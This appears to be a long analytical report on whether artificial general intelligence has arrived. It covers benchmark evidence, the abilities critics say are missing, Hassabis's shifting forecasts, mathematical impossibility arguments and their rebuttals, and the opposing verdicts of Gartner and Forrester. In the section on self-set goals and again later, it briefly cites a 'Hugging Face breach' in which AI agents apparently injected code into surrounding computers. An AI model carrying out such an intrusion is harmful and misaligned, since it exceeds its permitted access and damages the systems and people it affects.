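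Her own group did so with puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver studies a few examples, works out the rule that changes one grid into another, and applies it to a new grid. The group asked people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well. When their grid was correct, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. The models' other rules were either wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea. A stated rule may not be the rule the solver used, but the gap suggests that a correct answer from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a person.

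Pfungst guessed how Hans was producing his answers and used that guess to decide which conditions to change. The horse's failures under those conditions showed that he could not do arithmetic. We should test LLMs the same way. The fact that they work differently from people does not show that they lack general intelligence, but it gives us reason to look for tasks they cannot do. Sceptics then have to find failures broad enough to cover a substantial part of what people can do.

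### The abilities said to be missing

In an April 2026 interview, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said researchers still had to solve continual learning, memory and reasoning, and make AI more consistent, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. This was an expert's judgement rather than a test result, and he gave it five months before Astra came out. Other critics say AI also falls short in setting its own goals and in physical and social skills.

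#### Learning after training

People keep learning from experience, but an LLM's underlying knowledge does not update automatically when it processes new information. It can use a document supplied during a conversation, but the model itself does not change. Hassabis thinks this is not enough for AGI. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also note that Goertzel's account of AGI emphasised open-ended learning.

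This is the strongest item on the list, because learning is a large part of human cognitive work. A new employee spends months finding out which customers pay late and which of the firm's rules people ignore. None of this is in an LLM's training data. Developers could supply some of it through written notes or frequent retraining, and either method is acceptable under a definition based on tasks. But the system would have to master new work about as well as a person does.

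#### Lasting memory

Tom's Guide reports that AI assistants can lose track of important information over long conversations and struggle to connect details across tasks. This happens even though developers have enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

Software outside the model can partly make up for this weakness. Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. It seems fair to count such software as part of the machine, since a person who keeps a diary is still doing her own thinking.

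AGI needs lasting memory in some form. Chen and colleagues define AGI by which tasks a machine can do, and some tasks, such as managing a building project for six months, require such memory. Defenders of LLMs compare them to people with amnesia, who are still intelligent, but a person with severe amnesia could not manage that project.

#### Consistent reasoning

Hassabis, Mitchell and Marcus all stress consistency. Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested for it with puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what is the matching change to pqrs?" They then shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse.

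Those models are old, and Astra would probably do better. But even the latest systems have surprising gaps. Toby Walsh told ACS that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman ability in others. If they are right, we can infer less about an AI's other abilities from a silly mistake or a gold medal than we could about a person's.

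People contradict themselves too, so AGI cannot require perfect consistency. It does have to make few enough errors to finish a task, which is harder when the task is long. A system with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step would complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, assuming that the mistakes are independent and it never catches them. People usually notice that something has gone wrong and go back, so being able to correct mistakes may matter more than rarely making them.

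#### Self-set goals

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus include goal-directed autonomy in the original standard for AGI and say that LLMs lack persistent goals. But Legg and Hutter's definition measures how well an agent achieves goals, with the environment supplying the reward. An agent could score perfectly without choosing its own goals, so the definition does not support making self-set goals part of the standard.

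One Daily Nous reader dismissed reports that AI systems had pursued goals of their own, partly because chatbots did not ignore the user and start injecting code into the computers around them. The Hugging Face breach makes this argument look dated, although people had set the AI's task.

AGI must be able to turn a vague assignment into specific goals and drop those no longer worth pursuing, because managers and researchers do this every day. It does not need desires of its own, since an employee can do excellent work on a project she would never have chosen.

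#### Physical and social skill

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) lists embodiment and self-awareness among the essential ingredients of the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues more broadly that human thinking grows out of touch, movement, imitation and shared attention in infancy and is founded on people's ability to cooperate, while AI systems process information in isolation.

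The linguist Emily Bender argues that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns the patterns in their messages and begins to reply in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person asks how to make a weapon from sticks to fight off a bear, it cannot help because it has never encountered such things. LLMs now give sensible answers to many practical questions of this kind, so training on text has made them more capable than the example suggests.

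Physical tasks remain harder for AI. A Daily Nous reader pointed out that LLMs struggle with spatial reasoning, which animals and infants can do without language. He thought this weakness might be temporary, like their earlier trouble with arithmetic. LeCun's complaint about self-driving cars concerns the same weakness.

The claim that AI agents work in isolation is already out of date. In the experiment by Loru and colleagues, one agent chose the criteria, others collected and assessed pages, and a final agent combined their findings. This fixed division of labour is, however, far simpler than the way colleagues negotiate.

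Whether AGI needs these skills depends on which parts are cognitive. Noticing that a patient is frightened and deciding what to tell her are cognitive tasks, but lifting her is not. A machine without arms could still be AGI, but one that was very bad at understanding people or physical situations could not. Bearing responsibility is different because it depends partly on whether other people can hold the machine to account.

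### Which criticisms have aged

The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus appeared seven months before Astra. Since then, their claim that LLMs struggle with long tasks has weakened the most. AI agents now use tools and make decisions over many steps, and Tom's Guide attributes part of Hassabis's growing confidence to the agents' progress. The breach of Hugging Face also showed what such agents can do. The agents' dependence on people to set tasks and check results has weakened less.

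The three also played down AI's early successes with Erdős's problems. They argued that LLMs had searched and recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. Many mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis, so if they confirm the proof that Claude helped to complete, the obscurity of the problems will no longer explain AI's success in mathematics.

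Their economic evidence was already old and did not measure the systems of late 2026. They cited two studies from 2023 to show that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, and a 2025 report that only a minority of firms had seen meaningful returns. They also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Low returns can also result from slow adoption, since firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. But a cheap machine that could do almost all cognitive work should eventually have very large economic effects, and their continued absence would count against the claim that AGI exists.

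The objections about learning after training and reliability in new conditions have held up better. Higher test scores can refute them only if the tests measure those abilities.

### How "not yet" became "soon"

Someone who thinks AGI is hypothetical today may still expect it within a few years, and Hassabis is the clearest example. He defines AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He does not think it exists yet. His forecasts have changed quickly. His April and June statements come from The Paper, a Chinese news site, and the others from Tom's Guide.

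| Date of forecast | Time until AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | About 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Over ten months, he moved his earliest date about two years earlier and his latest about six years earlier. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in October. This shows that progress was faster than he had expected, but it does not make his newest date reliable. If he expects to keep moving the date earlier, he should move it now.

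Hassabis's view also calls for caution because he is chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which has a commercial interest in AGI. He has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide. However, his definition of AGI is stricter than that of Chen and colleagues. They require almost all human cognitive tasks, whereas he requires the brain's full range, so he could agree with them about everything today's LLMs can do and still put AGI two or three years away.

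## Arguments that general AI is impossible

Hassabis expects AGI within a few years, and Marcus and his co-authors claim only that nobody has built it yet. A few researchers go further and argue that nobody ever will. The two most detailed recent arguments are mathematical. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody can construct the models a general AI would need. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues that no method could train a general AI in a feasible time. Both arguments are about what machines can do and don't depend on whether machines could be conscious.

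### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a claim they first made at book length in 2022, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are materialists, so they think the mind is entirely physical. They start by distinguishing logic systems from complex systems. Explicit equations capture the behaviour of a logic system. A complex system has parts that affect one another, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They count all organisms, including humans, as complex systems.

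Landgrebe and Smith argue that every algorithm a computer runs implements a mathematical model, and that mathematics can model a complex system only partly, approximately and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce human intelligence, however fast the computer.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review essay on their book, objects that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can predictively model. That definition makes it easy to conclude that nobody can model a complex system, but much harder to establish that the brain is one. He also notes that the specialists they cite on complex systems disagree with them and call such systems "algorithmic".

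Landgrebe and Smith made a more definite prediction in an earlier version of the argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that AGI requires the ability to converse as people do, and that no machine could master this in full generality. They gave three reasons: no known type of mathematical model fits dialogue; people use language in so many ways that nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine; and speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid, so the examples would be incomplete anyway. At the time, they could also point out that nothing from ELIZA to Siri had come close.

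GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's Turing test does not refute the claim, because a five-minute chat is not dialogue in full generality. But Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that a conversational machine with AGI would have to discuss an open-ended variety of topics without special effort from the human, which LLMs now do fairly well. All three obstacles applied to LLMs as much as to Siri, so they were evidently easier to get around than the argument required.

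### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average of a quantity along a single history, taken over a longer and longer time, approaches its average across all the histories the process might have had. You can then learn about the others by observing one history for long enough. If the process is non-ergodic, the average over time either settles on a different value or never settles.

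The standard definition of ergodicity applies to systems whose probabilities stay the same over time. Such a system is ergodic if its states cannot be divided into two sets, each with a probability above 0, that the system never moves between. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that the average over time in any such system equals the average across all its possible states. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which each molecule is equally likely to be in any part of the bottle. They say that heating or shaking the bottle makes the motion non-ergodic.

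They take a second example from Ole Peters's work on economics. A player stakes everything she has on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The typical player loses about 5% a round, even though the average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. This is because one head and one tail leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she started with, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round.

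An example with four players shows how both figures can be right. Each starts with $100 and plays two rounds, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of heads and tails. They finish with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, exactly what two rounds of 5% growth would give, yet three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is more than $13,000, but the typical player has about 52 cents, because a tiny number of players with enormous winnings keep the average up. Using that average to predict one player's result would almost certainly give the wrong answer.

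### From the gamble to machine learning

Developers train a model by reducing its average error on a set of examples, which is called the empirical risk. If *f* is the model, *x* an input, *y* the right output and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, the empirical risk over *n* examples is

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

What they really want to reduce is the true risk, the penalty they should expect on cases drawn from the whole distribution:

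R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)].

A model's error on its training examples is a good guide to its error on later cases only if both come from the same fixed distribution. A spam filter might make almost no mistakes on last year's email and still fail this year because spammers have changed their wording. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so a machine will always face some situations from outside the distribution it was trained on. Excellent results in training and testing therefore don't guarantee that it will perform well later.

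The lack of a guarantee does not show that the machine will fail. People also have no guarantee that tomorrow will resemble today, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, yet they learn a great deal from experience.

A non-ergodic process can also be easy to learn. Suppose someone draws one of two coins from a bag and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average across all possible histories is 50% heads, but any single history settles at 90% or 10% because the tosser never switches coins. The process is therefore non-ergodic, yet after about twenty tosses an observer will know which coin it is and can predict the rest as well as anyone could. Peters's gamble is easy to learn too. A computer can simulate it perfectly, and anyone who watches a few rounds can work out both multipliers.

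Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system. Their argument therefore depends less on ergodicity than on whether the world keeps changing in ways that nothing in a machine's past could prepare it for.

Some change of this kind is certain, and it is a problem for an LLM that stops learning when its training ends. Hassabis similarly says that AGI needs continual learning, but he treats this as an unsolved engineering problem, whereas Landgrebe and Smith treat it as a permanent barrier. Their mathematics does not rule out a machine that keeps learning as its surroundings change.

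Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction. They dismiss most existing benchmark scores because of leaked questions and faulty tests, but expect that constantly renewed tests, built from material withheld from training, will show that machines cannot handle sequences of tokens they have never encountered. The new Olympiad problems set each year are roughly this kind of test, and LLMs have done well on them. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that new Olympiad problems still resemble old ones, but they would then have to say how unfamiliar a task must be and check that people can do tasks that unfamiliar.

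### Could a computer simulate a brain?

The best-known objection to claims that AGI is impossible comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so if Deutsch is right, a powerful enough computer could simulate a brain, and the simulation could do whatever the brain can do.

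Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They also argue that simulating a brain would require writing down the equation that governs it and measuring the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or any way to make the measurements. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

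The last answer misses the point. A simulated person would only need to respond to her surroundings about as well as a real person does. Real people cannot predict an open environment either, and each of them also lives through only one history.

The answer about measurement is much better, since it is hard to imagine anyone recording the state of every particle in a living brain. But it turns a mathematical impossibility into a practical one. Landgrebe and Smith say that simulation may be possible in principle and that their claim is about what anyone can obtain in practice. Rapaport had made this complaint about the book, arguing that they show at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques. They write that complex systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model", but they would also need to prove that nobody will ever discover another type, and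 they do not.

A useful simulation probably would not need so much detail, either. A slight fever or a cup of coffee changes the arrangement of particles in a person's brain, but she can still do her job, so her abilities cannot depend on the exact position of every particle. How much detail they do depend on is an open question in neuroscience.

### Does a general AI need a model of the brain?

The objection from physics is about copying a brain, which may not be necessary to build general AI. But in their book, Landgrebe and Smith say that engineers could reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software.

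Rapaport replies by distinguishing simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the other if it also follows the same procedure. Two programs can put a list of names in the same alphabetical order by different steps, and the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants a sorted list. This report defines AGI by which tasks a machine can do, so simulation is enough. Even simulation is more than AGI requires, because human abilities vary. Rapaport, citing a colleague, says that a machine only has to perform within the human range, and that there is no generic brain for it to copy.

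Landgrebe and Smith also ask AI to be more reliable than people are. They write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers are not that reliable, and that the cars should be judged by whether they cause fewer serious accidents overall. Landgrebe and Smith's demand for prediction is just as hard to justify. They say we cannot build models that predict what will happen in a conversation, but two old friends can talk without being able to predict each other's next remark.

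They offer one reason to think that only the whole system is enough, which is that brain disease and intoxication can badly impair thinking even though they damage only part of the brain's functioning. This is good evidence that human thinking depends on most of the brain, but it does not show that all thinking does, just as a bird failing to fly with a broken wing does not show that every flying thing needs feathers.

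The most serious difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith's argument comes from their own supporting claim that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. They define intelligence as this ability. But a brain is a finite physical object with finite experience. A woman who moves to a new country at thirty has seen only a tiny part of the world, and much of what she learned no longer applies. She manages without an adequate mathematical model of her new surroundings, so coping with a changing world does not require one.

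Landgrebe and Smith would probably reply that the brain can manage without a model because it is not a computer, whereas a program is nothing but a model. LLMs make this less convincing. Engineers chose a general structure and a training method, and training produced the rest, without anyone first writing down the rules of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith call the result a huge, implicit and partial model. If partial models can do what LLMs do now, only further experience will show how much more they can do.

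### The Ingenia theorem

Even if a program with general intelligence is possible, somebody has to find it. This is a problem for defenders of AGI who rely on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to any desired accuracy. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it. But as Landgrebe and Smith rightly say, the theorems do not show that training will find that network.

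van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that it will not, at least in any realistic time. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they assume for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation. AGI is then possible in principle. They argue that building it by machine learning is intractable, which means that the resources required become astronomical as the situations become more complex.

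A method is tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the size of the problem. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps is not tractable. With *n* = 20, it takes about a million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second. With *n* = 100, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer called Dr Ingenia. She can collect as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, with no errors or bias in the data. She may use any training method, including ones nobody has yet invented. Her problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to use these examples to find a program that behaves roughly as people do.

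To state it formally, they write each situation *s* as a string of *n* binary digits and each behaviour as another string. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia has a limit *K* on the length of her program. She must find, with a probability that is not negligible, a program *A* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

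The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above it. "Not negligible" means the margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are humanlike in every situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. They chose this extremely low standard deliberately, because they reasoned that if even this is intractable, the real task must be harder.

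The Ingenia theorem is the claim that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof is by reduction: it shows that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, you receive examples that each pair a string of digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. You are promised that either some efficient program below a certain size predicts the single digit perfectly, or no program of that size predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to say which is true. Although the two cases are very different, Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable.

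Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. You could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and human behaviours, run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best. If the best program did clearly better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If it didn't, you could conclude with high confidence that no perfect program exists. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

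Like most results of this kind, the theorem assumes that certain hard problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. This is a small weakness, because many other results depend on the same assumption.

van Rooij and colleagues draw large conclusions from it. They say that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only to people who do not test it carefully. They also deny that engineers could build the separate abilities one at a time, because joining them together would then have to be intractable.

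### Guerzhoy's objection

The proof has a serious gap, which the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identified within months. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that van Rooij and her colleagues use one symbol for two different things. It stands for a distribution of human behaviour when they introduce the problem, but in the proof it can stand for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently.

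This matters when Dr Ingenia's method receives the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those examples have nothing to do with people, so a method that learns human behaviour might be useless on them. The contradiction arises only if her method works on every distribution. The proof therefore rules out a fast method that can learn anything. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no learner can pick up certain efficiently computable patterns from examples, but this does not show that human behaviour is one of those patterns.

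Guerzhoy shows that the proof would also rule out kinds of learning that are known to be possible. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in 2012 researchers trained a neural network to classify them. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the right labels for ImageNet" throughout the proof leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the proof would also imply that learning to label the photographs is intractable. This example is open to the objection that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while results about intractability concern problems that grow without limit. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids that objection, because learning to tell dark images from bright ones is easy for images of any size, yet the proof would imply that it is intractable too.

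This argument mistakenly applies a worst-case result to a particular case, which may be easier. For example, in 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved, on the same unproved assumption, that finding the right settings for a neural network with only two hidden units and one output unit is intractable in general. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that this does not make every practical case of training hard. Developers now routinely train networks with many billions of adjustable numbers.

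Guerzhoy reports that the paper and van Rooij herself have defended the proof by suggesting that its restriction to distributions a computer can sample efficiently is significant. The restriction is real, but Guerzhoy argues that it is far too weak, because it still allows distributions full of strings that no human would ever produce, whereas real behaviour is highly structured. A record of human chess games, for instance, has to follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and Guest still rely on the theorem in their later writing.

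Another possible defence of the proof is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones that nobody could learn from examples. One such algorithm is a hash function, which scrambles its input into a string of apparently random digits. A person could compute one by hand, and a machine that saw only her inputs and results would learn nothing useful. But she would need instructions, and a machine that had read the same instructions could follow them too. If the data also included her working, the machine would have even more to learn from. Guerzhoy says that anyone who wants to repair the proof this way must show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is interesting in itself.

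A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of humanlike behaviour, which nobody has. And it would have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The network that learned ImageNet had a structure suited to images, so it could succeed where a blind search would fail. Similarly, a child learns to behave like a human from a few years of examples, but she starts with a brain that evolution has shaped for the purpose.

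Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. He accepts that researchers may never find the right biases for training AGI, and he agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. That point still stands, but it is much weaker than the claim in their abstract.

Current LLMs give a further reason to doubt the conclusion. Only a minute fraction of all possible strings of letters would make a sensible reply to a typed question, and an LLM usually produces one of them, which is enormously better than chance. This conflicts with van Rooij and colleagues' claim that the AI systems people actually build fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Their best reply is that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, and that LLMs will fail at some greater level of complexity. Perhaps they will, but a conversation of several thousand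 words already has far too many possibilities for anyone to list. The success of LLMs at this length suggests that human conversation is one of the learnable distributions.

In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) points out that the Earth, a physical system, produced creatures that use language. Guerzhoy argues that if this were intractable for any physical process, then either the usual assumption about hard problems is false or our existence is almost unbelievably lucky. This argument does not affect the theorem itself, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, but it does count against the broader claim that no engineering method could succeed in a realistic time. Evolution took billions of years, though, and nobody knows how much of that time a deliberate designer could save.

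### Dreyfus, Searle and Penrose

Long before LLMs existed, philosophers and scientists argued that machines could never think like people. Three of their arguments still come up often, and each has a different target.

Hubert Dreyfus doubted that computers could match human abilities. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people deal with everyday life through bodily skill and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that nobody can write these down as rules. The leading AI programs of his day followed explicit rules, and he was largely right that they would cope badly outside simple, artificial settings. LLMs do not depend on hand-written rules, so this part of his case no longer applies. His point about the body is still debated. Landgrebe and Smith make a similar one, arguing that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, so no suitable training data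 could ever exist. This seems too strong, because a robot can collect data about a practical skill by recording its own attempts to pick up a cup.

John Searle concluded from his Chinese room thought experiment that running a program is never enough to produce understanding, but he assumed that the man in the room gave good answers. If Searle was right, a machine might do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can without understanding any of them, and it would still be AGI as defined here. Landgrebe and Smith say their claim goes one step further than Searle's, because they deny that any program could sustain such a conversation.

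Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued that no ordinary computer could match a human mathematician's understanding. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that for any consistent set of mechanical rules that covers basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose claimed that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so her understanding cannot consist in following such rules. The usual reply is that she can see this only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and she would have no way of knowing that for rules complicated enough to describe a human mathematician. Even if Penrose is right, a machine that failed only on statements of this kind could still do almost every cognitive task that people do. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose also allows that human thinking may be computation of some sort, though not the sort that today's computers perform.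 If so, his argument would not rule out a machine that used the same physical process as the brain.

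## Gartner's view that general AI may never exist, and what forecasters say

Landgrebe, Smith and van Rooij give mathematical reasons why nobody will build AGI. Gartner says that AGI does not exist and, according to press accounts, thinks it may never arrive, but offers no mathematical argument. A rival firm has declared the opposite, and several groups of experts have made numerical estimates.

### What Gartner sells and what it means by AGI

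Gartner advises companies on which technologies to buy and when. It publishes free summaries and webinars but charges clients for the full research, such as *The AGI Claims Navigator* (2025), which offers a method for rating competing AGI forecasts and planning around them. Gartner therefore has a commercial interest in AGI seeming confusing, though this does not make its judgements wrong. It says that its analysts work without outside influence. It also warns readers of *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) that the research consists of opinions and should not be taken as fact.

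Gartner defines AGI as a machine's ability to match or surpass humans "across all cognitive tasks". The machine must also learn and adapt on its own in a wide range of physical and virtual environments, pursuing goals that people set or new ones.

This is a very high standard, because if "all" is meant literally, a single exception is enough to fail. A machine that did every office job better than the staff but could not learn to write a decent song would not be AGI. Nor would a program that could do the office jobs and write the song but could not learn to work in a kitchen or on a building site. Chen and colleagues compare the machine with one person, whereas Gartner compares it with humanity as a whole.

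One of its analysts goes further in *Tech FutureSight*. Aron (2025) writes that the true benchmark of progress towards AGI is tackling problems "beyond human cognitive abilities". A machine that equalled the best human at everything would still not meet that benchmark, so it is closer to a test for superintelligence than for AGI. Even Chen and colleagues do not claim that any current system meets either standard.

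### More than ten years away

Gartner's Hype Cycles are annual charts that place new technologies in five phases, from the first excitement, through inflated expectations and disappointment, to widespread productive use. Gartner also estimates how long each technology will take to reach mainstream adoption. The June 2024 *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* put AGI in the slowest category, more than ten years.

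Mainstream adoption can come long after a technology first works. In the same table, Gartner put autonomous vehicles five to ten years from mainstream adoption, although people in some places were already using them. Its estimate for AGI is therefore consistent with someone building the first AGI well before 2034.

The stronger claim comes from press accounts of a second chart, which Gartner published that August. According to Fudzilla (2024), Gartner concluded that AGI is "at least a decade away if it ever happens". The full document is available only to clients. Gartner (2024) expressed no such doubt in its press release about the chart, writing that systems able to do any task a human can were slowly beginning to move "from science fiction to reality". Even if Fudzilla's paraphrase is accurate, we can infer little from it about how likely Gartner thinks it is that AGI will never exist,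 because someone who gave AGI a 95% chance of arriving eventually could also say "if it ever happens".

In 2025, Gartner kept its estimate of more than ten years for AGI and rated its maturity as "embryonic", according to Spotlight AR's *Key Findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2025* (2025). On 1 October 2026, four weeks after Astra's release, Gartner (2026) published an overview of its latest AI Hype Cycle that does not mention AGI, so it neither renews nor withdraws the forecast. The overview is about what AI systems cost and whether companies can account for what those systems do. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of costs, unclear value or poor risk controls.

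### Five perspectives on AGI

Gartner describes five perspectives on AGI for clients who have to plan without knowing who is right, and suggests what to watch for under each.

| Perspective | Main reason for holding it | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent | Models are improving fast, and investors have put in billions of dollars | Innovations that exceed expectations |
| Impossible | Real intelligence needs a living body and is probably too complex to build | Hype dies down, advances slow and attention shifts to new approaches |
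| Unpredictable | Intelligence is relative, so nobody knows what form AGI would take | None; Gartner advises following the discussion |
| Irrelevant | Systems that solve hard problems in one field matter more | New kinds of problem arise from AGI-like systems, or the expected date keeps receding |
| A vision | AGI is useful as a guiding ideal, even if nobody reaches it | Many kinds of company put AGI in their mission statements |

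Only the first two perspectives are clear predictions about whether AGI will exist. The others are compatible with several answers. For example, a health minister might expect AGI by 2030 and still think a system that only designs drugs would be a better use of public money.

Some of the signs are also poor evidence. Hype died down and progress slowed after the failed forecasts of the 1960s, but the field recovered, so another slowdown would not show that AGI is impossible. OpenAI has had AGI in its mission since 2018 and is trying to build it, so including AGI in a mission statement does not show that a company considers it an unreachable ideal.

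Gartner does not endorse any of the five. Its own position, stated in the May 2025 webinar *The Future of Artificial General Intelligence* and repeated that August, is that AGI does not exist. It lists the claim that AGI is impossible as other people's view, so it is inaccurate to cite Gartner as saying this. It also attributes the latest dates it gives to unnamed "others", who think AGI is unlikely before 2050 and "maybe not even by 2100".

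Gartner's statements are not entirely consistent. An announcement for another Gartner session says that AGI "doesn't yet exist" and also that it is "fundamentally — a belief". If AGI is only a matter of belief, Gartner cannot also report its absence as a fact. The remark about belief is close to the position of Gartner analyst Philip Walsh, who compares intelligence to beauty.

### Why Forrester reached the opposite verdict

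Forrester, a competitor of Gartner's, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges Astra by criteria the firm had written down in August 2025. This gives Forrester's claim an advantage over Brockman's and Huang's, because Forrester could not choose its standard after seeing the result.

Forrester had defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. It expected the first between 2026 and 2030. A competent AGI works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision and carries out related tasks over several days. It can identify gaps in its knowledge but can't reliably fill them, and it uses memory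 and self-criticism to improve its work.

Forrester then assessed Astra on the three abilities in its definition.

- **Tool-building:** Astra wrote its own libraries of Python code while playing the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Nobody had told it to. Forrester considers this more than the first stage requires, which is only combining existing tools.
- **Learning:** Astra noticed what it did not know and refined its approach during the test. But it kept nothing once the run ended, and it needed a harness that improved its memory. Forrester thinks it only just passes.
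- **Collaboration:** Current models can clarify a goal by discussing it with the user, though unreliably. They do not adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up the shared understanding that colleagues have.

The criteria have a serious flaw. Forrester's general definition requires a system to act autonomously across domains, but its first stage requires only one domain and close supervision. A narrow AI program that only did tax returns could meet that description. Astra is much broader than a tax program, but its "competent AGI" label doesn't depend on that breadth.

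Forrester's evidence is also thin. Forrester relies heavily on one benchmark of games and does not show that Astra can carry out related tasks over several days, which is part of its own description of the first stage. It says this stage came a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, although its own forecast had included 2026.

| | Gartner's AGI | Forrester's "competent AGI" |
|---|---|---|
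| Range | All cognitive tasks | A specific domain |
| Level | Matches or surpasses humans | Effective under close supervision |
| Learning | Autonomous, in physical and virtual environments | Learning within one session is enough |
| Goals | Pursues set or new goals on its own | Clarifies goals with people |
| Verdict | Does not exist | Exists |

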